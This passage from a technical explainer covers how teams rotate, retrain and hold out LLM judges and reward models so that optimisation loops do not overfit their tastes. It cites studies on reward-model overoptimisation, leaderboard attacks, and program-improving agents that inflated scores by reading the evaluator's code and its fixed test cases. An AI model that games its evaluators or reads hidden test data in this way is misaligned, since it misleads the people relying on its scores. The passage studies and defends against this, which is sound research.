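A team can use many judges without asking all of them about every candidate. It can share out the scoring so that each judge sees only part of the work. This is *evaluator rotation*, and it takes several forms:

- cycling through a fixed pool, so that judge 1 scores the first answer, judge 2 the second, and so on
- picking a judge, or a wording of the judge's instructions, at random for each call
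- bringing in new judges every round
- keeping one evaluator but retraining it each round on the search's latest outputs

Cycling through evaluators or picking them at random doesn't change the pool, so a search can still overfit to that pool's preferences. Bringing in new evaluators makes this harder. Retraining corrects an evaluator's errors on the outputs it now has to score, but the retrained evaluator is only as good as the people or models that supply the new labels.

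No published experiment seems to have compared rotating judges with fixed ones inside an optimisation loop. The evidence comes from studies that score finished models, rotate test questions within a loop, or retrain reward models.

### Sharing the calls among five judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out how best to divide a limited number of judge calls. They write the score that one judge gives one answer by a particular model as

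score = panel mean + question effect + answer effect + judge's offset + residual

The panel mean is the average score the whole pool would give this model over infinitely many repetitions. The question effect comes from how hard the question is for the model, and the answer effect comes from chance variation in what the model writes. A judge's offset is how far above or below the panel mean that judge scores this model on average, so the offsets across the whole pool add up to zero. The residual is everything else that affects the score.

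Write Q, A, J and R for the variances of the question effects, answer effects, offsets and residuals. Suppose a model answers n questions m times each, and K judges from a pool of T score every answer. The variance of the model's average score is

Q/n + A/(n × m) + R/(n × m × K) + (J/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

More questions shrink every term except the last, which disappears only when the whole pool takes part.

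Using T judges doesn't require T times as many calls. With B calls per question, the team can have all the judges score a few answers, or have each judge score different answers. If five judges all score one answer, their average still depends on how lucky that answer was. If the team picks a judge at random for each answer, some judges score more often than others, so their offsets don't cancel. Having the judges take turns scoring different answers avoids both problems.

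| Who scores the answers | Variance, leaving out Q/n | Different top model, 5 calls per question | Different top model, 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | J + (A + R)/(nB) | 51.3% | About 50% |
| A random judge for each answer | (A + J + R)/(nB) | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| All T judges for each of B/T answers | (T × A + R)/(nB) | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| Judges in turn | (A + R)/(nB) | 20.0% | 0.2% |

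*How often the top-ranked model on MT-Bench differed from the full panel's choice.*

The percentages come from an experiment with five models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and all five judged every answer on a scale from 1 to 10. Zhu and colleagues then drew 5,000 random subsets of these scores for each allocation. They also ran the experiment on MindEval, a benchmark of 50 simulated therapy conversations, where a single judge picked a different top model in 20% of draws and the other three allocations never did.

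MT-Bench was the harder case because the panel put the three best models within 0.14 points of each other. For GPT-5.2, the variances were 0.339 for J, 0.076 for A and 0.564 for R. With five calls per question, these give a standard error of 0.58 points with one judge, which is enough to distort such a close ranking. The standard error falls to 0.05 when judges are chosen at random or all five score each answer, and to 0.04 when judges take turns. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using several judges, and having them take turns adds a little more without extra calls.

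When the number of calls doesn't divide evenly among the judges, the cycle continues into the next question. The team should shuffle the questions first, because otherwise one judge might get all the mathematics and another all the poetry.

### What a cycle leaves for a search to exploit

Because each evaluated model has its own set of offsets, the offsets reflect both a judge's severity and its tendency to favor particular models. On MindEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every other model below the panel mean and itself 0.41 points above it. On MT-Bench, Qwen tied for first place in its own scoring, but the panel ranked it last.

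Cycling through the five judges gives each of these preferences a weight of one fifth, the same weight as if all five judged everything. It doesn't remove the preferences, because correctness here is defined by the panel mean. Any error that all five judges share also counts as correct.

A search that keeps the candidate with the best cycled score therefore optimises the average taste of the same five judges in every round. In the earlier formula for a panel's error, P/k + N/(k × r), cycling raises k from 1 to 5 with little extra effort, but k stays at 5 however long the search lasts.

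Zhu and colleagues include a judge's biases on particular questions and answers in the residual, which they treat as independent noise that shrinks with more calls. This is reasonable for a finished model, whose answers may or may not end with a numbered plan. But once a search has made every answer end with one, a judge that favors plans scores every answer higher, and more calls no longer reduce this bias.

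Picking judges at random has the same limitation and adds some noise. Randomising only the wording of the instructions is weaker still. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library that draws a judge prompt at random for each call so that the model in training can't fit one fixed prompt. The paper reports no test of this feature, and the judge is meant mainly for evaluation reports, not for training.

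Rewording an evaluator's prompt should reduce overfitting to preferences that depend on the wording, but not to those of the underlying model. At the correlation between prompts in the Amazon study (0.53), even unlimited prompts for one model are equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges.

### New judges in every round

If the team replaces its judges every round, no single judge's taste can guide the whole search. This may improve the result or only make the scores more accurate, depending on how much the judges' accumulated preferences would otherwise have harmed the result.

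In the thirty-round chatbot example, where nothing limited how far answers could improve, using three fixed judges raised the answers' quality by 33 and their fit to those judges' own preferences by 11. With three new judges each round, quality would still rise by 33, because each new panel's tastes would distort its choice as much as the fixed panel's did. Later judges wouldn't share the earlier judges' tastes, so their scores wouldn't include the extra 11. Rotation would therefore correct the team's estimate of its progress without making the chatbot any better than fixed judges would.

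Rotating judges improves the result when satisfying their preferences limits the quality the search can reach, as in the linear model. This example again uses D = 4, with ten rounds of judging.

| Judges | How far the search moves each round | Quality reached (S = 0) | Quality reached (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed judges, one deciding each round | All the way to that judge's favourite | 45% | 41% |
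| Three fixed judges together | All the way to the panel's favourite | 65% | 55% |
| Three new judges each round | All the way to the new panel's favourite | 65% | 55% |
| Three new judges each round | Halfway to the new panel's favourite | 85% | 65% |
| Three new judges each round | To the favourite of all thirty judges, averaged | 94% | 68% |

*Percentages of the best attainable quality. S is the squared length of the deviation that all judges share.*

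Bringing in new judges doesn't help if the search fully optimizes for each panel, because the final candidate then suits only the last three judges. To benefit from all thirty, the search has to take small steps or average new verdicts with earlier ones. For the same reason, a team with a fixed pool should cycle through its judges within a round, as Zhu and colleagues do, rather than give each judge a separate round.

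Rotating through thirty judges instead of keeping three fixed raises quality from 65% to 94% without extra verdicts, since three judges score each round either way. But this gain assumes the judges' errors are independent. When they share a deviation of S = 1, quality reaches only 68% with thirty judges. If errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's nine language models, with the same total deviation, replacing three fixed judges with thirty would raise quality only from 50% to 57%. Rotation should therefore help much more with people, or with very different kinds of evaluator, than with similar language models.

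### What happened when a loop rotated its test questions

The closest thing to a controlled test changed the questions instead of the judges. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. In each generation, the model received its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of questions.

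The loop normally used the same set of questions in every generation. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with a set of 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Drawing new questions in every generation prevented a lucky score in one generation from carrying over into the next comparison, but the final held-out gain was no higher. Hu and Tang tried this in only one setting with three runs, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

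They also describe a mechanism, lock-in, that could make a fixed set less harmful than it looks. An instruction that wins partly by luck keeps its inflated score on those questions, and later versions have to beat that score. This can block real improvements, but after the first generation, only 4 to 39% of new versions were better than the instruction they would have replaced.

On a fixed set of questions, each version that wins by luck makes the next harmful change harder to accept. Using new questions each generation removes this protection. Suppose a team compares four new versions with the current one on 16 new questions, and all four are really 2 percentage points worse. With noise typical of these experiments, at least one will look better about 70% of the time. If the team accepts the apparent winner each time, accuracy falls by about 1.4 points per generation on average, even though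 every accepted change looks like an improvement.

The measured errors fit this account. When a new version replaced an instruction that the loop had already selected on the same 16 questions, its gain was overstated by an average of 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for new questions. But Hu and Tang didn't separate lock-in from other causes.

Rotating evaluators could produce the same drift. If most proposed rubrics are worse than the current one, each new panel creates another chance that evaluators will prefer one of them for reasons the next panel won't share.

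Averaging scores over rounds reduces this risk. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) presents a prompt optimiser that draws a new batch of examples in each round, scores every shortlisted prompt on that batch, and adds the results to a running average for each prompt. One unusual batch therefore can't easily displace a prompt that has already been scored on many others.

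*CRAFT* (2026) uses a more regular rotation. The optimiser divides its validation data into eight subsets and uses one per round, so an eight-round search uses each subset once. It also keeps a running average of each prompt's scores. But a prompt that enters in round six is averaged over different subsets from one that entered in round one, so some of the difference between their averages may come from the examples. A team that rotated judges and kept running averages would have the same problem, and some of the difference might also come from how severely each judge scores.

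When programs evolve by competing with each other, their opponents keep changing, and a program can get better at beating current opponents while losing its ability to beat older ones. Researchers in evolutionary computation can guard against this by keeping an archive of past opponents and testing new programs against a sample of them. Similarly, a search that rotates judges could bring back a few earlier judges in each round alongside the new ones.

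Short searches may produce little overfitting for rotation to correct. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked for gains specific to one judge after six rounds of revising research proposals. They found no moderate or large ones, though the comparisons involved at most 40 proposals.

### Retraining the evaluator on current outputs

Reward models are less reliable on outputs unlike their training data, so developers often collect new preferences on the search's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Wahi distinguishes this cycle, in which the evaluator and the system adapt to each other, from one where the system adapts to a fixed evaluator, and warns that a defence against one may not work against the other.

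Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this cycle four times with a language model of 410 million parameters. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.) Each round had three steps:

1. The language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters, which stood in for human labellers, picked the better one.
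2. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters, learned from these choices.
3. The language model trained against the small reward model for 6,000 steps.

After one round, the true score, given by the large model, fell below zero once training had moved the language model far from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at the same distance if each round restarted from the original language model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Every version of the experiment still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

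Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked best. By round four, this meant four times as much data as in round one, which may explain part of the advantage. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, so current data helps even when there isn't more of it.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With the small reward models, averaging their scores or their weights was no better than using the newest one alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the result from pooled data.

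Starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's model, damage from earlier overoptimisation persisted, and the average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final models produced steady improvement, but the results didn't match those from restarting with the original model.

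Restarting loses little in this setting because the preference data retain what earlier rounds revealed. A search over objectives that restarted from its first rubric would lose thirty rounds of work unless it had kept the judges' verdicts in a form that could guide a new search.

The same large reward model supplied every label and the final score, so this experiment can't show whether the language model overfitted to its labeller. It does show that retraining brings a reward model closer to whoever labels the data. If the same three people label every round, the reward model learns to match their judgments more closely, including their personal tastes. To protect against those tastes, a team has to change the labellers as well as retrain the reward model.

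A team that uses a prompted language model as its judge can rewrite the judge's instructions instead of retraining it. *PromptOps* (2026) tested this on streams of 500 turns in which the material being judged changed partway. After the change, rewriting the instructions made the judge better than one with fixed instructions again, but usually didn't return it to its earlier performance. Instructions tuned to old feedback sometimes seemed too specialised for the new material, although the experiments don't establish overfitting as the cause. Responding quickly to small amounts of feedback worked best, but required more frequent rewriting.

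### What changing judges costs

When the judges change, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. Suppose the first panel gave the original medical chatbot 60 out of 100 and the tenth panel gives the current one 66. The chatbot seems to have improved by 6 points. But if the tenth panel also scores the original and gives it 70, those judges rate the current chatbot 4 points worse.

The original chatbot serves as an *anchor candidate*, which every new panel rescores so that the team can compare rounds. The new panel also needs to rescore the current winner before it competes with its own variations. This second score is also a held-out check on the previous round, because the new judges did not help choose that winner.

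Anchors easily reveal a difference in severity, but a new judge may also rank the candidates differently. Zhang and Yang had the old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same set of research proposals.

| Change of judge | Top 30% that changed | Increase over rescoring with the same version | Pairs tied in the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 12 points | 18% |
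| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 35 points | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 14 points | 86% |

The new Gemma scored weak proposals lower than the old one did and strong proposals higher, so no single adjustment could correct its scores. For both Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. The new Mistral still wrote comments specific to each proposal, but it gave 93% of proposals the same score, so a search that relied on its scores would have chosen almost at random.

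Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before a new judge scores anything important. The judge scores 48 anchors, of which 12 are sound, 12 are flawed and 24 are ordinary proposals. The team then asks, in this order:

1. Do the scores still distinguish between proposals? If more than half are identical, or sound and flawed anchors score about the same, the team shouldn't use the judge.
2. Does the new judge's order differ from the old judge's by more than either judge's order differs from its own on a repeat? If so, the team should rescore its candidates with the new judge.
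3. Has only the general level of the scores moved? Then the team can adjust for it.

The choice of anchors affects how strict a new evaluator appears. The new Gemma looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on other proposals. In a long search, the first round's candidates may become poor anchors because they lack the features that later rounds have selected. Adding a recent winner to the anchors every few rounds would help.

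These were successive versions of the same model, whereas a team that rotates judges would usually choose different models. Zhang and Yang found that switching to another model family was at least as disruptive. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that removing one model family from a balanced panel changed the winner in 2.2% to 13.4% of comparisons. An all-Qwen panel differed from the balanced panel in 22.1% of comparisons, and an all-Gemma panel in 58.3%.

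Rotation works by exposing preferences that one panel has and the next lacks. When a new panel picks a different winner, the change may reflect such a preference, or the new panel may be a worse judge. Deciding which requires evidence of quality from outside both panels.

New judges also need preparation. People need instructions and practice, and a language model needs a prompt that someone has checked against human scores. A check on only a few examples can be misleading. The code-quality judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* matched the reference scores far less often on the full set of folders than on the few used to tune it. If a team prepared thirty judges this way, all of them might be unreliable. If it also tuned them all on the same few examples, they could share errors that rotation would never expose.

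Rotation also eventually uses up a finite pool of judges. A search that uses three new judges in each of thirty rounds needs 90. A hospital could perhaps find 90 patients, but finding 90 physicians would be harder, and there are far fewer than 90 independently developed families of language models. Once the pool runs out, the search has to reuse judges who have already influenced it.

A fixed panel can use judges more efficiently than rotation. In the earlier worst-case calculation for the chatbot search, using a new panel every round requires about four times as many judges as using one fixed panel that reveals only which rubric won, for the same guarantee. Judges used in the rotation are also unavailable for the final check, so a team with twelve physicians has to decide before the first round how many to keep out of the search.

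## How can a team limit and detect overfitting to its judges?

A search can exploit a judge's taste only if it receives information about that taste, so a team can limit overfitting by giving the search less information about each verdict. To measure the overfitting that remains, the team needs held-out judges.

### Giving the search less information

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for analysts who want to check many ideas against one holdout set. The analyst can use a separate training set freely but can query the holdout set only through a program. For each question, such as a classifier's accuracy, the program takes these steps:

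1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst who rarely overfits learns very little about the holdout set and can keep asking questions almost indefinitely. With n holdout examples, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as fewer than about n² of them count against the budget.

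Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with a coin-flip label and 10,000 random attributes. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the best 500. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on an ordinary holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout's estimate was off by at most about 4 points. When 20 of the attributes carried some information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

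The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. To guarantee an error below 0.1 for the 240 rubrics in the chatbot search, the proof would require about 1.5 million judges, even with a budget of one.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, needs no training set. It shows a contestant only the best score so far, and that score changes only when a new submission beats it by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the best score is 0.80. Submissions scoring 0.795, 0.803 and 0.808 leave the display at 0.80, but one scoring 0.814 changes it to 0.81, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. Clear improvements are rare, so the worst-case error after k submissions grows only as the cube root of log(kn)/n, compared with √(k/n) for ordinary scores.

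Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality through the Ladder. It produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, and only two of the top ten changed places in the final ranking. The replay shows that the Ladder would have ranked those submissions sensibly, but it does not show what contestants would have submitted if they had seen less feedback.

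The margin is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also gave a version that requires an improvement of one standard error. Zheng (2015) described an attack on this version in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*. The attacker submits a list of ones and zeros, then repeatedly swaps a one with a zero. When two lists differ on only two of n labels, the difference in their scores has a standard error of about 1.4/n, so a swap that corrects both labels gains 2/n and always passes. A rubric search could exploit the same weakness by accident. If a judge scores every answer slightly higher for ending with a numbered plan, the gain hardly varies from question to question, so its standard error is small and even a tiny gain will pass.

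A fixed margin resists this attack but requires a lot of data. Zheng estimates that a leaderboard needs about 1,000 examples to be accurate to 0.1 and a million to be accurate to 0.01. A contestant with ten accounts raises the requirement about tenfold, because each account receives its own feedback. A search with ten parallel branches has the same effect if each branch keeps its own record, so all branches should compete against one shared record.

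Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback to a single bit. In one version of their experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had set a new record. They fixed a limit of 50 models and 7 records in advance. The first model always sets a record, so the number of possible histories up to the seventh record is the number of ways to choose 6 of the other 49 positions, about 14 million. A margin that covers every history is

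√(ln(2 × number of histories ÷ δ) ÷ (2n))

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance of error allowed for that record, here 0.05/7. With 5,000 examples, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. A sharper formula for classification tasks gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points.

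On all eight tasks, the restricted explorers matched or slightly beat explorers that saw every score. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the explorers mostly choose between quite different strategies, so knowing whether a model set a record is enough to guide them. The restriction might do more harm when the search is making fine adjustments to a nearly finished prompt.

### Testing each change before accepting it

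The one-bit method counts any improvement as a record, including one that is pure luck. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a stricter procedure called REUSE for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Each round has five steps:

1. A language model proposes up to K modified versions of the current system, using development data and the record of earlier decisions.
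2. REUSE runs each version and the current system on the same evaluation tasks, and counts the tasks that only one of the two passes.
3. A version that is no better than the current system would win each of these disagreements with a probability of at most one half. REUSE calculates how often coin flips would produce at least as many wins.
4. If that probability is low enough, the new version replaces the current system. If several versions qualify, REUSE takes the one with the largest measured gain.
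5. The search learns only which version REUSE accepted, if any.

In round t, after p earlier acceptances, the allowed chance of error for each version is

α ÷ [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here α is the allowed chance of error for the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had an acceptance. The number of possible histories is C(t − 1, p) × K^p. Within any one history, the evaluation tasks have no further influence on what the search proposes, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE divides α among all the possible histories.

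The standard for accepting a new version therefore rises steeply. Suppose α is 0.05, each round has eight versions, and half of the allowance goes to the test (the rest goes to an estimate of total progress). If a new version and the current system disagree on 100 tasks, the new version has to win 67 of them in round one, and 89 in round 100 if three versions have been accepted by then. With 2,000 tasks and disagreement on a tenth of them, the smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 points to 6.0.

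In return, the probability that all accepted changes are real improvements is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds only if the evaluation tasks played no part in earlier development and the search receives no information about them except REUSE's decisions.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a standard data set for predicting forest cover types. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds. They used a separate set of 50,000 examples to determine which accepted changes had really helped.

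| Rule for accepting a change | Real gain in accuracy | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that didn't help, all 30 runs | Overstatement of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| 5% test for each version | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 5% split evenly over all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

*Results with 2,000 evaluation examples. Gains and overstatements are in percentage points.*

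REUSE accepted no useless changes, while about one in five of the changes accepted by the simplest rule didn't help. The benefit of REUSE in this experiment was knowing which changes had worked, since the simplest rule produced an equally good classifier and overstated the gain by less than half a point.

REUSE's large advantage over the evenly split test is harder to explain. REUSE's formula sets the higher threshold for most of the 200 rounds, so the two loops must also have tested different candidates. With 10,000 evaluation examples, the advantage shrank to 0.29 points, with gains of 7.19 points for REUSE and 6.90 for the evenly split test.

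### What these guarantees mean for five judges

All of these guarantees depend on sample size. For a team worried about overfitting to its judges' tastes, the sample is the panel of judges. If five judges replace the 5,000 examples in Bertran and colleagues' formula, the margin on a 100-point scale is 75 points for the first record and 149 for the seventh. Reducing the seventh margin to 10 points would take about 1,100 judges.

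REUSE could never accept a change with only five judges. The probability that all five would prefer a new rubric by chance is 1 in 32, but the threshold in the first round of the example is 1 in 1,280. That round would require eleven unanimous judges, and round 100 would require 53 after three acceptances.

A team could instead apply REUSE to one judge's scores on thousands of questions. The guarantee would then hold for that judge's scores, including any extra marks for numbered plans. REUSE would correctly certify that a rubric that produces more numbered plans scores higher with this judge on new questions.

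Limiting feedback can still slow overfitting to a small panel, especially compared with passing on written comments. But even a single bit can reveal that a judge likes numbered plans. In the thirty-round chatbot example, the search used only which rubric won each round, and the panel's own preferences still added 11 to the final score.

Withholding comments also has a drawback, because comments can identify real faults. Elganayni and colleagues' loops relied on comments, and the gains carried over at least partly to another judge.

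### Hiding how the evaluator works

A search can also learn about an evaluator by reading its code. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in three systems that use language models to improve programs. The main task was to write a program that filters noisy signals. Each system ran three times with access to the evaluator's code, which contained the fixed test signals, and three times without access.

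| System | Test signals used in the search | New signals of the same kinds | New kinds of signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| CORAL, four agents | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |
| Average | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

*Change in score when the system could read the evaluator's code. Without access, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.74.*

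On average, reading the code raised the measured score by 0.093 but the score on new kinds of signal by only 0.009. The single-agent system, however, kept about half of its gain. The code contains the scoring rule as well as the test signals, and understanding the rule better can lead to a better program. With three runs per setting on one task, the losses of 0.020 could be due to chance.

The results suggest that a team should explain the scoring rule and hide the test cases. Ai and colleagues' system, EvoTrias, gives the programming agent a public description of the objective, the constraints and the meaning of each measure. It instructs the agent not to read the evaluator's code, blocks attempts to open those files and, where possible, runs the evaluator as a separate service. Hiding the code made little difference on a second task, packing 26 circles into a square, because that task has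 only one case and a program that fits it perfectly has solved the task.

A team can hide a language-model evaluator's identity, prompt, reference answers and questions from the search. The search then cannot copy an answer or tailor a candidate to a known question, but a language model may still predict what another language model will score highly, as the optimising model did in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*.

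### Keeping some judges out of the search

Suppose the team building the medical chatbot can recruit nine physicians. It uses three as judges in the search and holds six out, then proceeds as follows:

1. Before the first round, the team divides both the judges and the questions between the search and the final check. It puts all language models from one company on the same side, because regrading by a second company's model has exposed gains that suited the first company's judges. Physicians who trained together might also belong on the same side.
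2. After the search, both groups score the starting chatbot and the winner on both sets of questions, in random order and without knowing which is which.
3. For each judge, the team subtracts the starting chatbot's score from the winner's. This removes differences in severity.
4. The team compares the average gains and calculates their uncertainty from the differences between judges.
5. If a held-out judge's verdict influences any decision about the search, the team stops treating that judge as held out.

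The team might find these gains, in points out of 100:

| | Questions used in the search | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges used in the search | 14 | 12 |
| Six held-out judges | 6 | 5 |

*Invented results.*

The gain shrinks by only 1 or 2 points with new questions but by 7 or 8 with new judges. If the team had held out questions but no judges, it would have reported a gain of 12 points on new questions and found almost no overfitting.

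The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of judges. Suppose the six held-out judges' individual gains on the new questions are 12, 9, 7, 4, 1 and −3. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 5.5, so the standard error is 5.5/√6, or about 2.2. With six judges, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way, from −0.7 to 10.7. Because the interval includes zero, the team can't be confident that physicians in general would prefer the winner.

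Treating every verdict as independent would give a very different interval. With 200 new questions, the six judges give 1,200 pairs of scores. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would run from 3.3 to 6.7. That interval shows how precisely the team has measured these six people's average opinion, but it is little help in estimating the opinions of others.

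The search judges' scores rose by 12 points on the new questions, while the estimated rise for physicians in general is between −0.7 and 10.7. The team can therefore be fairly sure that its panel's scores rose more than those of physicians in general would have, even though it can't be sure that the chatbot improved. Eight held-out judges with the same spread would have narrowed the margin from 5.7 points to 4.6, enough to distinguish a gain of 5 from zero.

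Held-out judges are harder to find when they are language models, because few independent model families exist. With only two held-out judges, the multiplier is 12.7 instead of 2.57, which makes the interval so wide that it is nearly useless. Reporting each judge's verdict separately is better, since an average would hide disagreements like the one over the science model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

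Retiring held-out judges matters because a team that dislikes their verdict can otherwise keep searching and ask them again. If each worthless candidate has a 5% chance of passing a check and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. Reusing the same judges also lets their tastes shape the search. A retired judge can still join the search loop, where a new perspective may help.

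To find out when overfitting began, a team can have held-out judges score the winner of every round and keep the results sealed until the search ends. Comparing those scores with the search judges' scores then shows where the two diverged. If the team then picks, for example, the round 12 winner because the held-out judges scored it highest, the held-out scores have become part of the selection, and only judges who haven't taken part can give an unbiased estimate of that winner's quality.

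### A lead that outside judges confirmed

Outside judges sometimes confirm a search's results. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B compare the answers produced by pairs of prompts. Their method focused on the most informative comparisons and wrote new variations of the leading prompt. Llama also wrote the prompts and graded the final answers, so the results could easily have reflected its own biases.

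Wu and colleagues tested ten prompts from their method and ten from SPO, a rival method that also uses a model to compare answers. Four outside models graded the same saved answers to questions people typed into a search engine.

| Grader | New method | SPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (used in the search) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
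| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

*Average grades on a scale from 1 to 5.*

The average lead among the outside graders was 0.15, close to Llama's 0.18. The 95% interval, based on differences between graders, is about 0.06 to 0.24, and it stays above zero even if the two Claude models count as one judge. So the lead was probably not just a result of Llama's scoring biases.

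This result doesn't show that the prompts improved. If both methods had overfitted to Llama by the same amount, their scores would be equally inflated and the lead wouldn't change. Comparing them with the starting prompts would reveal this shared overfitting. The graders also had reference answers, so they relied less on taste than judges who see only the answers being graded.

Wu and colleagues also had ten graduate students compare answers from the two methods on 20 questions for which Llama had graded the answers differently. On average, 87% of the students preferred the answer that Llama had graded higher. This supports Llama's grades on those questions, although the students could share its bias toward a particular style.

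### Errors that all the judges share

Held-out judges can't expose a mistake they share with the search judges. If a panel like Kohli's nine language models overrates the winner by 10 points, a new judge of the same kind would reveal only about 1.5 points of that error.

The compress-and-reproduce test can miss such mistakes too, so a team needs some evidence that doesn't depend on judges like those in the search.

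Questions with known answers are the simplest source. Wu and colleagues tested their method on Geometric, a set of multiple-choice problems, without giving the judge, Llama, the correct answers. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama chose the prompt with the correct one only 59% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. In a test with 20 prompts of known accuracy, the search found the best prompt by the fourth round with a perfect judge, but with Llama as the judge, its leading prompt stayed between about sixth and eighth place. Choosing the final prompt by its accuracy on problems with known answers, instead of by Llama's preferences, raised test accuracy by 11.4 percentage points.

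Most of what a medical chatbot does has no answer key, but a team can include some questions with known answers. If judges' scores rise while accuracy on these questions stays flat or falls, something is probably wrong. The team should keep the accuracy results out of the search, or the chatbot may improve only on those questions.

The team can also test the judges before starting a search by removing a crucial fact from sound answers, or inserting a false one, and checking whether the scores fall. Edits like these exposed the faulty reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* before any training.

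Expert reviewers can find faults that nobody thought to plant. They should compare a random sample of answers from the starting candidate and the winner without knowing which is which. At least some should work without the search's rubric, because the rubric alone reversed the outside judges' preference in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Experts also have individual tastes, so two physicians are still a small sample.

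Outcomes are the measure that depends least on anyone's opinion of the answers. For the medical chatbot, the team could measure how many users with urgent symptoms seek care. But if 70% of these users seek care with the starting version and 75% with the new one, a trial would need about 1,250 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that size might be practical for a final comparison of two chatbots, but hardly for 240 rubrics.
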